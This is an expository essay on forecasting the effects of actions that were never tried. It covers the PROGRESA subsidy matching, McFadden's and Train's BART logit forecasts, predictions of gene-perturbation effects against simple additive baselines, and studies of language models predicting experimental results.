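The equation is useful only if the control villages contain families with income y + τ and child wage w − τ. At the actual subsidy, Todd and Wolpin left out the 10 to 11% of cases in each group that had no adequate match.

They also made predictions for subsidies that Mexico didn't try. At half the original amount, every case had a match. At one and a half times the original, 37 to 39% of the girls and 57 to 64% of the boys fell outside the data. Subsidies for girls were at least as large as those for boys in every grade, so it isn't obvious why more boys fell outside the data, and the paper doesn't explain it.

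The predicted effect for all boys rises from 2.1 points at the original subsidy to 3.1 at the larger one, but the first figure is an average over 89% of the sample and the second over only 36%. Some of the difference could come from which boys were included.

Even these shares may be optimistic, because the test for an adequate match was lenient. Todd and Wolpin estimated how densely the data covered each combination of wage and income, and kept a case if the density exceeded a very small cut-off. If they used the same averaging windows here as in the predictions, a case could be kept on the basis of a single child with the right family income and a wage within about 120 pesos.

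### Why a child at home breaks the step

In the theory so far, a child who isn't in school must be working. Todd and Wolpin show that the argument fails if the child can also do neither. Let l be 1 if the child stays at home without working, and 0 otherwise. Consumption with the subsidy is then

$$c = y + w(1-s-l) + \tau s = (y+\tau) + (w-\tau)(1-s-l) - \tau l$$

(The paper's equivalent of the last term has the wrong sign, but this doesn't affect its conclusion.) Because the τl term remains, no change in wage and income can reproduce the subsidy.

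The two families in the earlier example show why. They still have as much to spend as each other if the child goes to school or if the child works. But if the child stays at home, the subsidised family has 660 pesos and the matched family has 860, because the matched family gets the extra 200 pesos whatever the child does, while the subsidised family gets them only if the child goes to school.

Matching would therefore understate the subsidy's effect on enrolment, because staying at home is more attractive to the matched family. This might be one reason the forecasts for girls were too low, if some girls who weren't in school were helping at home instead of earning wages. Todd and Wolpin don't test that explanation.

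A forecast is still possible with a third option, but the researcher has to assume a specific formula for the family's preferences and calculate the family's choice from it. If the formula is wrong, the forecast will be wrong, even if the data cover every relevant wage and income.

A subsidy that rises with years of schooling causes a similar problem, because attending this year also brings a larger payment closer, and a lower child wage today doesn't have that effect. PROGRESA's payments rose with grade, jumping from 135 to 210 pesos for girls at the start of secondary school, but the forecasts treated each year's decision separately. In a 2004 paper, Todd and Wolpin had instead used the control data to fit a full model of how families make decisions over time. They report that it predicted the programme's effects well, but it required many more assumptions.

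### How a new railway enters a model of commuting

In the early 1970s, the San Francisco Bay Area was building an electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). The economist Daniel McFadden wanted to know whether a model of how people chose between cars and buses could predict how many would take the train. A team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed them again in 1975, when BART was running (McFadden 2002, *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*).

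The model was a logit model. It gives each way of getting to work a score V, which is a weighted sum of attributes such as cost, time on the vehicle and time spent walking. The probability that a commuter chooses option i is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

where the sum covers every option open to that commuter. Researchers estimate the weights from the choices people have already made. In a version that Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, estimated on 771 commuters from before BART opened, each minute of walking lowered the score by 0.0689. Spending the equivalent of one minute's wages lowered it by 0.0284. The ratio of the two is 2.43, so commuters behaved as if avoiding a minute's walk was worth 2.43 minutes' pay.

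To add BART, a forecaster estimates the time and cost of each commuter's journey by train, calculates a score with the old weights, and includes the new option in the sum. None of the commuters surveyed had taken BART, but they had made choices involving time, money and walking.

This step depends on an assumption called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the logit formula, the relative probability of any two options is

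$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = e^{V_i - V_j}$$

No other option appears on the right-hand side. For each commuter, a new option therefore reduces the probability of every existing option by the same proportion, and the forecaster needs only the new option's score to calculate the new shares.

The assumption is often wrong. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The logit model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, so the share taking a bus rises from a half to two thirds. In reality, the blue bus would take its passengers almost entirely from the red one. The background paper for McFadden's award on the Nobel Prize (2018) website explains that this problem arises when a new option is a close substitute for an old one. A train is a closer substitute for a bus than for a car, so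 the model is likely to predict too many public transport users after BART opens.

### Two accounts of the BART forecast

McFadden reports that the model predicted BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, and that BART carried 6.2% in 1975. The official forecast had been about 15%. McFadden calls the team's prediction "spot on" but says it was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons", because the team had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport.

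*Decisiones económicas* (McFadden, 2001), the Spanish translation of McFadden's Nobel lecture, gives the same two figures and a standard error of 2.5 points for the prediction. An error of several points would therefore have been unsurprising, and McFadden says the team was lucky to come so close.

Train worked on the same project and tested a logit model from before BART opened against commuters' choices afterwards. The result looks much worse. The model predicted that 7.53% of commuters would walk to BART and take it to work, but only 0.63% did. It predicted that 12.3% would use BART in total, but 6.8% did. Its prediction for buses and trains together was 37% too high.

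Neither of McFadden's accounts mentions this discrepancy, but Train's paper contains the figures needed to explain it. After finding the large error for BART on foot, Train removed that option from the model, dropped the people who had chosen it, and calculated the shares again. This table combines some of the categories:

| Way of getting to work | Predicted, all options | Actual | Predicted without BART on foot | Actual without BART on foot |
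|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, reached by car or bus | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | removed | removed |

The last two columns match all eight figures in McFadden's table. The sample sizes also match. If the four commuters who had walked to BART were 0.63% of the sample, the sample contained about 635 people. Removing those four leaves 631, the sample size in McFadden's lecture.

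So the famous comparison of 6.3% with 6.2% almost certainly leaves out the option that the model predicted worst. Neither *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* nor the note under the table in the lecture mentions this omission. With that option included, the model predicted nearly twice as many BART users as there were. This was still closer than the official forecast of 15%, but by much less than McFadden's figures suggest.

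Removing the option was legitimate because independence implies that a model wrong about only one option should still predict how people divide among the others. The recalculation is therefore a fair test of the rest of the model. But Train could only tell which option to remove after BART had opened, so nobody could have used this test in 1972 to decide whether to trust the forecast.

The lecture's table also contains some better evidence for the model. The model had given the 39 people in the reduced sample who took BART an average probability of 29% of doing so, compared with 5% for everyone else. Data from people who could choose only between cars and buses had therefore helped to predict who would use a train.

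### The attribute that no earlier option had

Train looked for the cause of the error in the independence assumption, the value of BART's attributes and the data on walking times.

To test whether the independence assumption caused the error, Train fitted two models in which a commuter first chooses among driving alone, carpooling and public transport, and then picks a particular kind of public transport. These models allow a new rail service to take passengers from cars and buses in unequal proportions. They still overpredicted public transport use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original model. Train concluded that the assumption wasn't a primary cause. But the better model removed about two fifths of the error, so the assumption probably did matter.

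Train next considered whether people valued the same attribute differently on BART than on buses. A minute on a comfortable train might bother them less than a minute on a bus, and walking through a station's car park might be less pleasant than walking along a pavement. Tests on data from after BART opened showed no significant difference between BART and buses in how people valued time on the vehicle, time spent walking, or either of two kinds of waiting.

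Train found that the listed attributes missed something that affected whether people chose to walk to a station and take BART. Logit models usually give each option a constant, which covers the average effect of everything the model leaves out. Nobody could estimate BART's constants before it opened, so Train had assumed that walking to BART had the same constant as walking to a bus. When Train fitted a model to the later data, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower.

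If all commuters were alike, the score would have to drop by about 2.5 to lower the predicted share from 7.53% to 0.63%. At 0.0689 per minute, that is roughly equivalent to another 37 minutes of walking every day. Train's paper doesn't identify what put people off so strongly.

The walking-time data contained a separate mistake. To describe public transport in 1975, the researchers took a computer simulation of the system planned for 1980 and deleted the bus routes that didn't exist yet, but they forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining stops. In the data, the average walk to the bus was 1.78 times as long in the earlier sample as in the later one, although the bus system had hardly changed. Understating the later walks would make buses look too attractive, but it doesn't explain the error for BART reached on foot, because planners already knew where the stations would be.

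Train called these conclusions tentative and planned to repeat the tests with walking times calculated by hand. McFadden later advised asking people to make carefully designed hypothetical choices to find out how they perceive a new product before it exists.

### What a theory needs from the data

Both forecasts replace the action with a list of things that the theory says matter. Let z(x, a) be the values of those things when someone takes action a in situation x. The theory's claim is that

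$$E[Y(a)\mid x] = g(z(x,a))$$

for some function g that is the same for every action, old or new. For a school subsidy, z is an income and a child wage. For a commuter, it contains the times and costs of every available journey.

The new action no longer has to appear in the data, but its values of z do, in some combination of situation and action that people have already experienced. Positivity now applies to the theory's inputs instead of the action. This can make positivity easier to satisfy, because a subsidy with zero probability can correspond to wages and incomes that are common. The requirement can still fail, as the missing matches at the higher subsidy show.

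A forecaster can check whether the inputs fall inside the data, as Todd and Wolpin did, but it's much harder to check that the list of inputs is complete. People might have disliked walking to BART a little or a lot for reasons other than time and cost, and surveys taken before it opened would have been the same either way. Similarly, the firm's log would be the same whatever failover's true recovery rate. The forecaster has to assume a value for the missing attribute, as Train did.

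The firm from the earlier sections could use a theory to forecast the effect of failover in the same way. Suppose the standby copy of its service still runs the previous version of the software. If outages after a release happen because the new version is faulty, the service should recover once that version stops handling traffic. Rollback and failover both achieve this. The firm could then use its record of 270 recoveries from 300 post-release rollbacks to forecast a 90% recovery rate for failover in outages after a release.

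This forecast is sensible, and much better than the range of 0 to 100% that the log alone allows. But failover also sends all the traffic to standby machines that have never carried it. The logged outages provide no evidence of how those machines would perform, because neither restarts nor rollbacks involve them. If they are too slow, the forecast will be wrong for the same reason that Train's was.

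Restarts work best for outages at other times. For those outages, the firm would need to know what restarting changes before it could say whether failover changes the same thing.

### Which relationships survive a new policy

Even a complete list of inputs isn't enough if the new policy changes g itself. In 1953, Jacob Marschak treated forecasting the effects of a policy change before it happens as one of the hardest problems in empirical economics. As Todd and Wolpin explain, Marschak and later Leonid Hurwicz also pointed out that a forecaster doesn't always need a complete model of how people make decisions, because it can be enough to know the relationships that the policy won't change. The PROGRESA forecast, for example, used the link between wages, income and enrolment without working out the preferences behind it.

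Hurwicz argued in 1962 that whether a relationship is "structural" depends on which changes we are considering. The link between child wages and enrolment might hold when a village gets a small subsidy, but not when the government also builds a secondary school there. So a theory that gave accurate forecasts of one new policy's effects may still fail on another policy.

In 1976, Robert Lucas made a related argument about expectations, now known as the Lucas critique. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a relationship estimated under one policy can shift when the policy changes. A central bank might see in its records that unemployment is lower when inflation is high. If it then raises inflation on purpose, workers and firms will come to expect higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the old relationship may disappear.

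The same could happen with a school subsidy. A family in a low-wage village probably expects child wages to stay low for years, but a family offered a new government payment may doubt it will last. Even if both families have the same budget this month, the subsidised one might keep a child at work because it can't count on the money for the rest of the child's schooling. A large programme could also change wages. If enough children leave the fields for school, employers may have to pay the remaining children more, and a forecast based on the old wages would then overestimate enrolment.

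## Predicting a new action from the parts it shares with old ones

Often no theory lists everything that matters about an action. A forecaster can still describe each action by its features, learn from the records how features relate to effects, and use this to predict the effects of a new action whose features are known. The features can come from economic theory, like the income and child wage in the PROGRESA forecast, or from the steps of a plan, the chemical structure of a drug or a written description. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from biology, where researchers can withhold experimental results from a predictor and then check its forecasts against them.

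### When effects add and when they interact

Let φ(a) be the features of action a. The method assumes that

$$E[Y(a)\mid x]=h(x,\varphi(a))$$

for some function h, fits h to the actions in the data, and evaluates it at the features of the new action. This needs two conditions. The new action's features must lie within the range that the data cover, as a theory's inputs must, and h must stay the same for the new combination of features. Records of old combinations can't show whether it does.

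Suppose an outcome averages 10, part A of a plan raises it by 2, and part B raises it by 3. If A and B are 1 for plans that include the part and 0 for plans that don't, the average outcome is

$$10+2A+3B+\gamma AB$$

where γ is the interaction between the parts. The data contain plans with neither part (averaging 10), with only A (12) and with only B (13), but none with both. If the effects add, γ is 0 and the pair raises the outcome by 5. But AB is 0 in every record, so γ could be anything. The pair raises the outcome by 3 if γ is −2 and by 9 if γ is 4, and lowers it by 1 if γ is −6. All of these leave the same records, just as the strong and weak worlds did for failover.

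Each part is within its own range because the data include plans with and without it. Only the combination is missing. If we assume that effects add, we can still forecast the combination's outcome as 12 + 13 − 10 = 15, using only averages that the data contain.

"Effects add" also means different things on different scales. If A doubles a quantity and B triples it, the pair multiplies it by six if we add logarithms, but only by four if we add the increases of 100% and 200%. The firm's recovery rates can't simply be added, because after a release, restarts fixed 40% of outages and rollbacks fixed 90%, which sum to 130%. If the two remedies fail independently, doing both fixes 94%. If restarts fix only outages that a rollback would have fixed anyway, doing both fixes only 90%. No logged outage received both remedies, so the log is consistent with either figure.

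*Zero-shot causal learning* (Nilforoshan, Moor and colleagues, 2023) introduced CaML, an early general method of this kind. CaML treats each past intervention as a separate learning task, with some people who received it and some who didn't. It trains a single model across thousands of these tasks, using each person's history and the intervention's attributes. All the model needs to know about a new drug is the drug's attributes. In tests on medical claims and on cells grown in the lab, its forecasts for held-out interventions were more accurate than those of strong methods trained on data from those interventions. The two conditions still apply, so CaML could fail on a drug that works through a mechanism missing from the drug's listed attributes.

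### How the gene experiments work

A cell uses a gene by first copying it into RNA, so the amount of RNA from each gene shows how active that gene is. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers use CRISPR, a technology for targeting chosen genes, to turn a gene up or down in each of many thousands of cells. They then measure the RNA in each cell and record which gene they targeted. The action is the choice of gene to target, and the outcome is the activity of thousands of genes in the cell.

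Measuring a cell's RNA destroys the cell (Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, *OCCAM*, 2026), so nobody can observe the same cell before and after treatment. Researchers instead compare the average profile of treated cells with that of untreated ones.

If the data include perturbations of two genes separately but not together, they show what each gene does on its own, and only the interaction is missing. But if a gene was never perturbed, a feature that only identifies that gene is 0 in every record, so no method can learn that feature's effect. The forecast has to rely on features the gene shares with others, such as its known functions or the sequence of the protein it encodes.

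Some models can only recombine elements of their training data. In *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, Miladinović, Höppe and colleagues (2025) trained a model on combinations of perturbations, measurements and experimental settings. It predicts outcomes for new combinations of these, but they say it can't handle a setting missing from its training data.

Roohani, Huang and Leskovec designed the neural network GEARS to also predict the effects of perturbing unseen genes. It relates genes through the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. In *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, they tested it on genes held out from two screens of 1,092 and 1,543 perturbations. It outperformed an existing neural network, a forecast of no change, and a linear model based on an estimated map of which genes regulate which. The comparison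 did not include the simplest forecast that uses the data, the average response to the other perturbations.

### Simple addition against seven neural networks

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models: GEARS, CPA and five foundation models, which developers first train on large collections of cell measurements and then adapt to particular tasks. Two of the foundation models were scGPT and scFoundation. The other three (scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) weren't designed to predict the effects of perturbations, so the researchers added a linear step that turned their output into predictions.

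For unseen pairs, they used an experiment that had turned up 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. They trained the models on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62, repeating this with five random splits. The models competed against the sum of the two single effects:

$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_\varnothing$$

Here y_∅ is the average profile of untreated cells, and all the profiles are on a logarithmic scale. This is the same calculation as 12 + 13 − 10, done separately for each measured gene. It has no parameters to fit and uses no data on pairs.

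Across the 1,000 most active genes, every model had a substantially larger error than the sum. The result was the same for other sets of genes and other measures of accuracy.

Addition did well because interactions were rare. With 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes, 124,000 interactions were possible, and the researchers detected 5,035, or about 4%. The sum by definition predicts none of these, so a trained model could still be useful if it found them, but no model identified interactions better than a forecast of no change.

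That forecast is better at this task than it sounds. It differs most from the sum where the single effects are large, and it is partly right whenever a pair's effect is smaller than the sum. This "buffering" was the most common interaction, occurring in 2.3% of the measurements, while the pair's effect was larger than the sum in 0.6%. The neural networks also mostly predicted buffering. They rarely predicted an effect larger than the sum, and those predictions were even more rarely right. For most genes, the forecasts from scGPT, UCE and scBERT didn't change from one perturbation to another, which would make them useless for choosing between actions.

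Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had asked the models' developers to check their code, so it's unlikely that they simply ran the models badly.

### Unseen genes and the average response

For wholly unseen genes, the same researchers used three datasets in which experimenters had turned genes down. They left out CPA, which wasn't designed for this, and scFoundation, which needed genes that were mostly missing from the data. They added two simple competitors. One always predicted the average profile across the training perturbations, whichever gene was the target. The other was a linear model:

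$$\hat Y=G\,W\,P^{T}+b$$

Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers, and each row of P does the same for a perturbed gene. W links the two sets of descriptions, and b is the average profile. A gene that nobody has perturbed still needs a row in P. The basic version derives that row from how the gene's activity varied when researchers perturbed other genes.

None of the neural networks consistently beat either the linear model or the plain average. When the researchers gave the linear model the gene descriptions that GEARS and scGPT had learned, it performed as well as or better than those networks, so the networks' more complicated step from description to forecast had not improved the predictions.

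The linear model with P taken from perturbations in another cell type did consistently beat every other approach. It succeeded because the data included perturbations of the target gene in those other cells, without which P could not have described that gene. This is Heckman's P2, forecasting the effects of a known action in a new setting.

*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple baseline outperformed the best neural networks. *Systema*, which covers ten datasets, reports that predictions built from averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT.

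### How a correlation of 0.977 can hide a failure

Researchers have often scored these models by the correlation between the predicted and measured profiles. This makes forecasting look easy, as an invented example with four genes shows:

| Gene | Before | After | Predicted | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 0 | +1 |
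| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | +2 | 0 |

The forecast misses the only change and predicts one that didn't happen. Its correlation with the "after" column is still above 0.999, because gene 1 is far more active than gene 4 whatever anyone does to the cell. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes is −0.33.

Gao (2026) measured this difference in *The Delta Gap*. On 509 held-out genes from a screen of leukaemia cells, GEARS had a correlation of 0.977 overall but only 0.076 on the change. Predicting the average change every time scored 0.267. Gao used only 30 cells per perturbation because of limited computer memory, so GEARS might do better with the full data.

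Part of the explanation is how developers train these models. Piao, Kim and colleagues note in *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) that often only 1–10% of the measured genes respond strongly to a perturbation. A model trained to minimise the total error over all genes therefore does well by predicting little change anywhere. When Gao trained GEARS to also match the changes, its score rose to 0.179, still below the average-change forecast's score.

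Gao also tried averaging the measured responses to the 50 training perturbations most similar to the new one. This scored 0.211 when Gao used GEARS's forecasts to choose the 50, and 0.592 when Gao used the new perturbation's true response. So the training data did contain perturbations with effects like the new one's, but the features didn't show which ones they were.

Even correlation on the change can overstate a model's accuracy, because systematic differences between perturbed and untreated cells inflate it, according to slides by the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL, 2025). If almost any perturbation puts cells under stress, a model can score well by predicting the stress response every time. A stricter test is whether a forecast for one gene is closer to the measured result for that gene than to the results for others. Any method that makes the same forecast for every action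 scores 0.5 on this test, the same as chance. This test is also the most relevant to a planner, which has to choose between actions.

### Has newer work changed the result?

In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues blame the poor results on the measures of accuracy. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, call the earlier findings contradictory and report gains from foundation models.

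The most convincing improvement for unseen pairs comes from OCCAM, a fairly simple neural network that Bendidi and colleagues trained only on single perturbations. It predicts a pair's effect by applying the two single effects one after the other, in both orders, and averaging the results. On 111 held-out pairs, its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.853 with the measured changes, compared with 0.833 for the sum of the measured single effects, and its average error was about 16% lower. The sum was still better at telling pairs apart, and the two methods were almost equal at finding the genes that changed significantly.

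Some of OCCAM's advantage may come from smoothing out measurement noise, because it also did better on pairs whose effects almost exactly add. But its gain in correlation was twice as large on the pairs whose effects were furthest from additive (0.026 versus 0.013), so it probably predicts some real interactions as well.

In *Beyond Independent Genes*, Ruan, Quan and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.850 on unseen pairs, compared with 0.789 for the best of 13 earlier methods. Their main table omits the sum of single effects, which scored 0.833 in the OCCAM tests. Those tests used the same original experiment but processed the data differently, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would remain against simple addition.

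For wholly unseen genes, Piao and colleagues introduced AdaPert, which selects the genes most relevant to each target from a network of known biological relationships. It scored 0.619 on predicting the change in leukaemia cells, compared with 0.298 for GEARS. The main results don't compare AdaPert with predicting the average response, and Gao's figure for GEARS on the same type of cell was 0.076, so we can't use a baseline from one paper to judge results in the other. AdaPert's score of 0.711 for telling perturbations apart is better evidence, because predicting the average every time would score 0.5. GEARS scored 0.529.

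AdaPert seems to have learned something about the effects of particular unseen genes, though its predictions are still often wrong. The older conclusion that neural networks can't beat an average is too strong for the newest models, at least on this test. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says that "the jury is still out".

### Describing genes with existing knowledge

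Much of the progress on unseen genes may come from better descriptions of the genes rather than more complex models. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, compared eight methods on unseen genes in six datasets. The best overall was a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, that described each gene by its Gene Ontology entries. GEARS uses the same catalogue and did worse. The random forest also did better overall than predicting the average response, which was one of the eight methods. This is good evidence that a description can help to forecast the effect of an action absent from the training data.

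They also found a flaw in a common way of scoring forecasts. Many methods predict a single profile for each perturbation, and the scoring software copies it to match the number of real cells. The copies have no variation, so tiny predicted changes look statistically significant. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, copying multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6 without adding information. On one measure affected by this, the top-ranked method changed in 86.7% of comparisons when the researchers changed how many genes they counted.

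Linear models can do surprisingly well with descriptions learned by larger models. In Ruan and colleagues' table, a linear model using scGPT's gene descriptions beat nine of 11 more complex models, including scGPT itself, on one measure of correlation. scGPT resembles a language model in its design but is trained on measurements of cells instead of text.

GenePert does use text, fitting a regression to gene descriptions from a language model. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, compared such methods on perturbations that had been measured in some cell types but not in the one being tested. GenePert scored 0.39, slightly above the 0.38 of COMPASS-X, a variant of a method that had beaten GEARS, scGPT and the neural network State on the same kind of task. But a linear model that used only measured effects scored 0.47. As with Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' best model, measurements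 of the same action in other cells were more useful than a description of it.

Descriptions may also help least with actions that nobody has tried, which is where people need them most. Biologists often learn what a gene does by perturbing it, so a gene missing from a model's training data may have a detailed description only because someone has already done a similar experiment. *When gene summaries reveal the answers* (2026) compares ways of representing genes across several prediction tasks. For genes with at most ten publications, a model of protein sequences scored 45.3, while the best representation based only on text scored 43.0. An untried action is more like these little-studied genes than like well-studied ones.

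### A guarantee for actions outside the range

Under strong enough assumptions, a forecast can be correct even for actions outside the range of the data. Scholkemper and Mukherjee (2026), in *Causal Cellular Context Transfer Learning (C3TL)*, study known perturbations in new cell types. They note that without further assumptions, the effect in a new cell type could be arbitrarily different. They therefore assume that the perturbation and the cell type each contribute a hidden list of numbers, that these lists add, and that one fixed function turns the sum into the measured effect. The measured effects don't have to add, because the function can be nonlinear.

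In *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023), Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a guarantee for new actions. In their setting, an action A changes some hidden quantities Z, which in turn affect the outcome Y:

$$Z=MA+V,\qquad Y=\ell(Z)+U$$

M is a fixed matrix, ℓ can be any smooth enough curve, and V and U are other influences that don't depend on the action. If U averages zero, the result of setting the action to a is

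$$E[Y(a)]=E[\ell(Ma+V)]$$

The earlier proposal to raise a database's connection limit to 5,000, far above the 400 on record, is an example. Let A be the number of connections in use and Z the total demand for memory. At 10 megabytes per connection, 5,000 connections would need 50 gigabytes. Suppose a reporting program on the same server requests 50 or 60 gigabytes by itself on some nights. The log then records what happens to the database when demand is that high, although connections have never been the cause. The forecaster learns ℓ from those nights, uses the 10-megabyte rule to calculate the demand from 5,000 connections, and combines the two.

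The guarantee requires V to have full support, meaning that the other influences can move Z to any value. This is a positivity condition on the hidden quantities instead of on the action. Z doesn't have to be recorded, as long as the data include measurements X that Z determines and from which Z could in principle be worked out. The researchers proved that requiring the action's effect on Z to be linear then recovers Z up to a shift and a linear change of coordinates, which is enough for the forecast. U and V can also be related, because the method adjusts for V.

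The forecast depends mostly on the assumption of linearity, which determines the predicted effect of an untried action on Z. The records can support this assumption only for actions people have taken. If each connection needed 20 megabytes once there were more than 1,000 of them, a log that stops at 400 connections would not show the increase, and the forecast of 50 gigabytes would be far too low.

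Linearity also can't help with a completely new part. Failover would be an entry in A that is 0 in every record, so the firm couldn't estimate the column of M that gives its effect on Z.

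## Language models as forecasters of untried actions

For the forecasts in the last two sections, someone had to decide which features of an action matter and find records that contain them. A language model needs only a plain-English description of a plan to produce a forecast, usually with reasons, even if nobody has tried it.

That might be all the firm needs for failover. Other companies have written about their failovers, so a model trained on those accounts faces Heckman's P2, the problem of forecasting an intervention's effect in a new environment after it has been tried elsewhere. Forecasting is harder when no text describes both the action and its result.

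### Recall, analogy and derivation

Suppose some of the firm's outages last longer because of its own app. Customers make 800 requests a second, and the servers can handle 1,000. But the app resends every failed request three times, so during an outage the servers receive 3,200 requests a second, and restarting them doesn't help. An agent proposes that the app stop resending and show each affected customer a short puzzle. If the customer solves it, the app sends the request once more.

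A language model might forecast success because it recalls a nearly identical case. For example, a games company may have tried something like the puzzle when its login servers went down, and published an account. The model can't rely on recall if nobody has tried anything similar. A forecast based on recall fails if the two services differ in some way that matters, or if companies only write about tricks that worked. Researchers can test for recall by comparing a model's accuracy on results published before and after its training data ends, because it can only have memorised the earlier ones.

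The forecast could also come from analogy. Many websites put customers in an online queue at busy times, which usually helps, and the puzzle looks similar. But an online queue can run on separate machines. If the app has to fetch its puzzles from the servers that are down, no customer will see one. Analogies fail when two cases have similar descriptions but differ in the part that produces the effect. One test is to change only that part of the description and see whether the forecast changes. Another is to compare the model's forecasts with those of a simple program that finds the most similar recorded cases and averages their results.

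There is some direct evidence that models use analogy. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), researchers trained models further, then measured their predictions of life satisfaction on prompts outside that training. For three of the four main models, the predictions changed smoothly with how similar the prompts were in meaning to the training text. Training on irrelevant text in the same style had no such effect.

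Finally, a model could derive the forecast from general principles. A service can recover if demand stays below capacity. If a fraction q of customers solve the puzzle, the servers receive

$$800\,(1+q)$$

requests a second, which is below 1,000 as long as q is below a quarter. This needs no similar case, but it fails if the description leaves out an essential fact. Newly restarted servers, for example, might handle only 500 requests a second until they have reloaded their saved data. To test for derivation, researchers can change a number that matters. If capacity is 810 instead of 1,000, the plan works only if fewer than one customer in 80 solves the puzzle. A derived forecast should become much more pessimistic, although the most similar past cases are the same as before.

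Most forecasts will probably mix these sources. The derivation leaves q open, and a model might estimate it by analogy with how often people complete the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. But two worlds could contain exactly the same text while q is 5% in one and 60% in the other, which would mean 840 requests a second in the first and 1,280 in the second. General knowledge has narrowed the question a lot, from whether the plan works to whether fewer than a quarter of customers solve a puzzle, but no text contains the answer to that narrower question.

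Changing the description of an action and checking whether the forecast changes gives better evidence of which source a model used than asking the model does. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a forecasting prompt that tells the model to separate "direct empirical analogy" from "mechanism-based extrapolation". This makes the reasoning easier to check, but a model can attach a derivation to a forecast that it produced in some other way.

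### Experiments whose results the model couldn't have read

The best-known early test used survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to each version of an experiment, and used the difference between versions as the forecast. Across 476 effects from 70 preregistered experiments, the forecasts correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as good as human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain the accuracy.

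*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, the same team's 2026 version in *Nature*, reached similar conclusions but reported that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. The economist Steve Bickley puts the error at about a factor of two. A correlation doesn't reveal this error, because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. The team also tested forecasts of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that compare many treatments. The correlations were lower for these effects, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

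In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models much newer than GPT-4 the registered plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered the 862 questions from 21 papers whose results came out in May 2026 or later, after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting that average and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

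Vivalt took unusually thorough precautions against memorisation. The models had no web access and had to say if they recalled a result. They reported recalling no results from the papers in the study, but did report recalling some from papers that Vivalt had excluded because of earlier disclosures, so the check can catch at least some leaks. The models still beat the average when Vivalt dropped up to half of the sample, removing the papers they had forecast best. The study has no human forecasters for comparison, and well-documented experiments may be the easiest to predict, as Vivalt acknowledges.

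Results in the natural sciences have been much weaker. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) used 405 questions about physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after March 2025. Fifteen models without web search scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so guessing on those alone would score 10 to 13% overall. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer close to the best, so current models would probably do better.

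In *SciPredict*, models' accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average when experts supplied the relevant background knowledge. Most models did better when this included facts they could already state on request, but accuracy usually fell when the models wrote their own background notes. So the models often had the relevant principles available but failed to pick them out, which is a serious weakness if a forecast has to come from principles alone.

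### Forecasting whether a research idea will work

AI research is a good place to test forecasts of new actions because researchers constantly invent methods and can measure the results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea came out after the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, about the same as guessing, and 77% after training on 6,000 older pairs.

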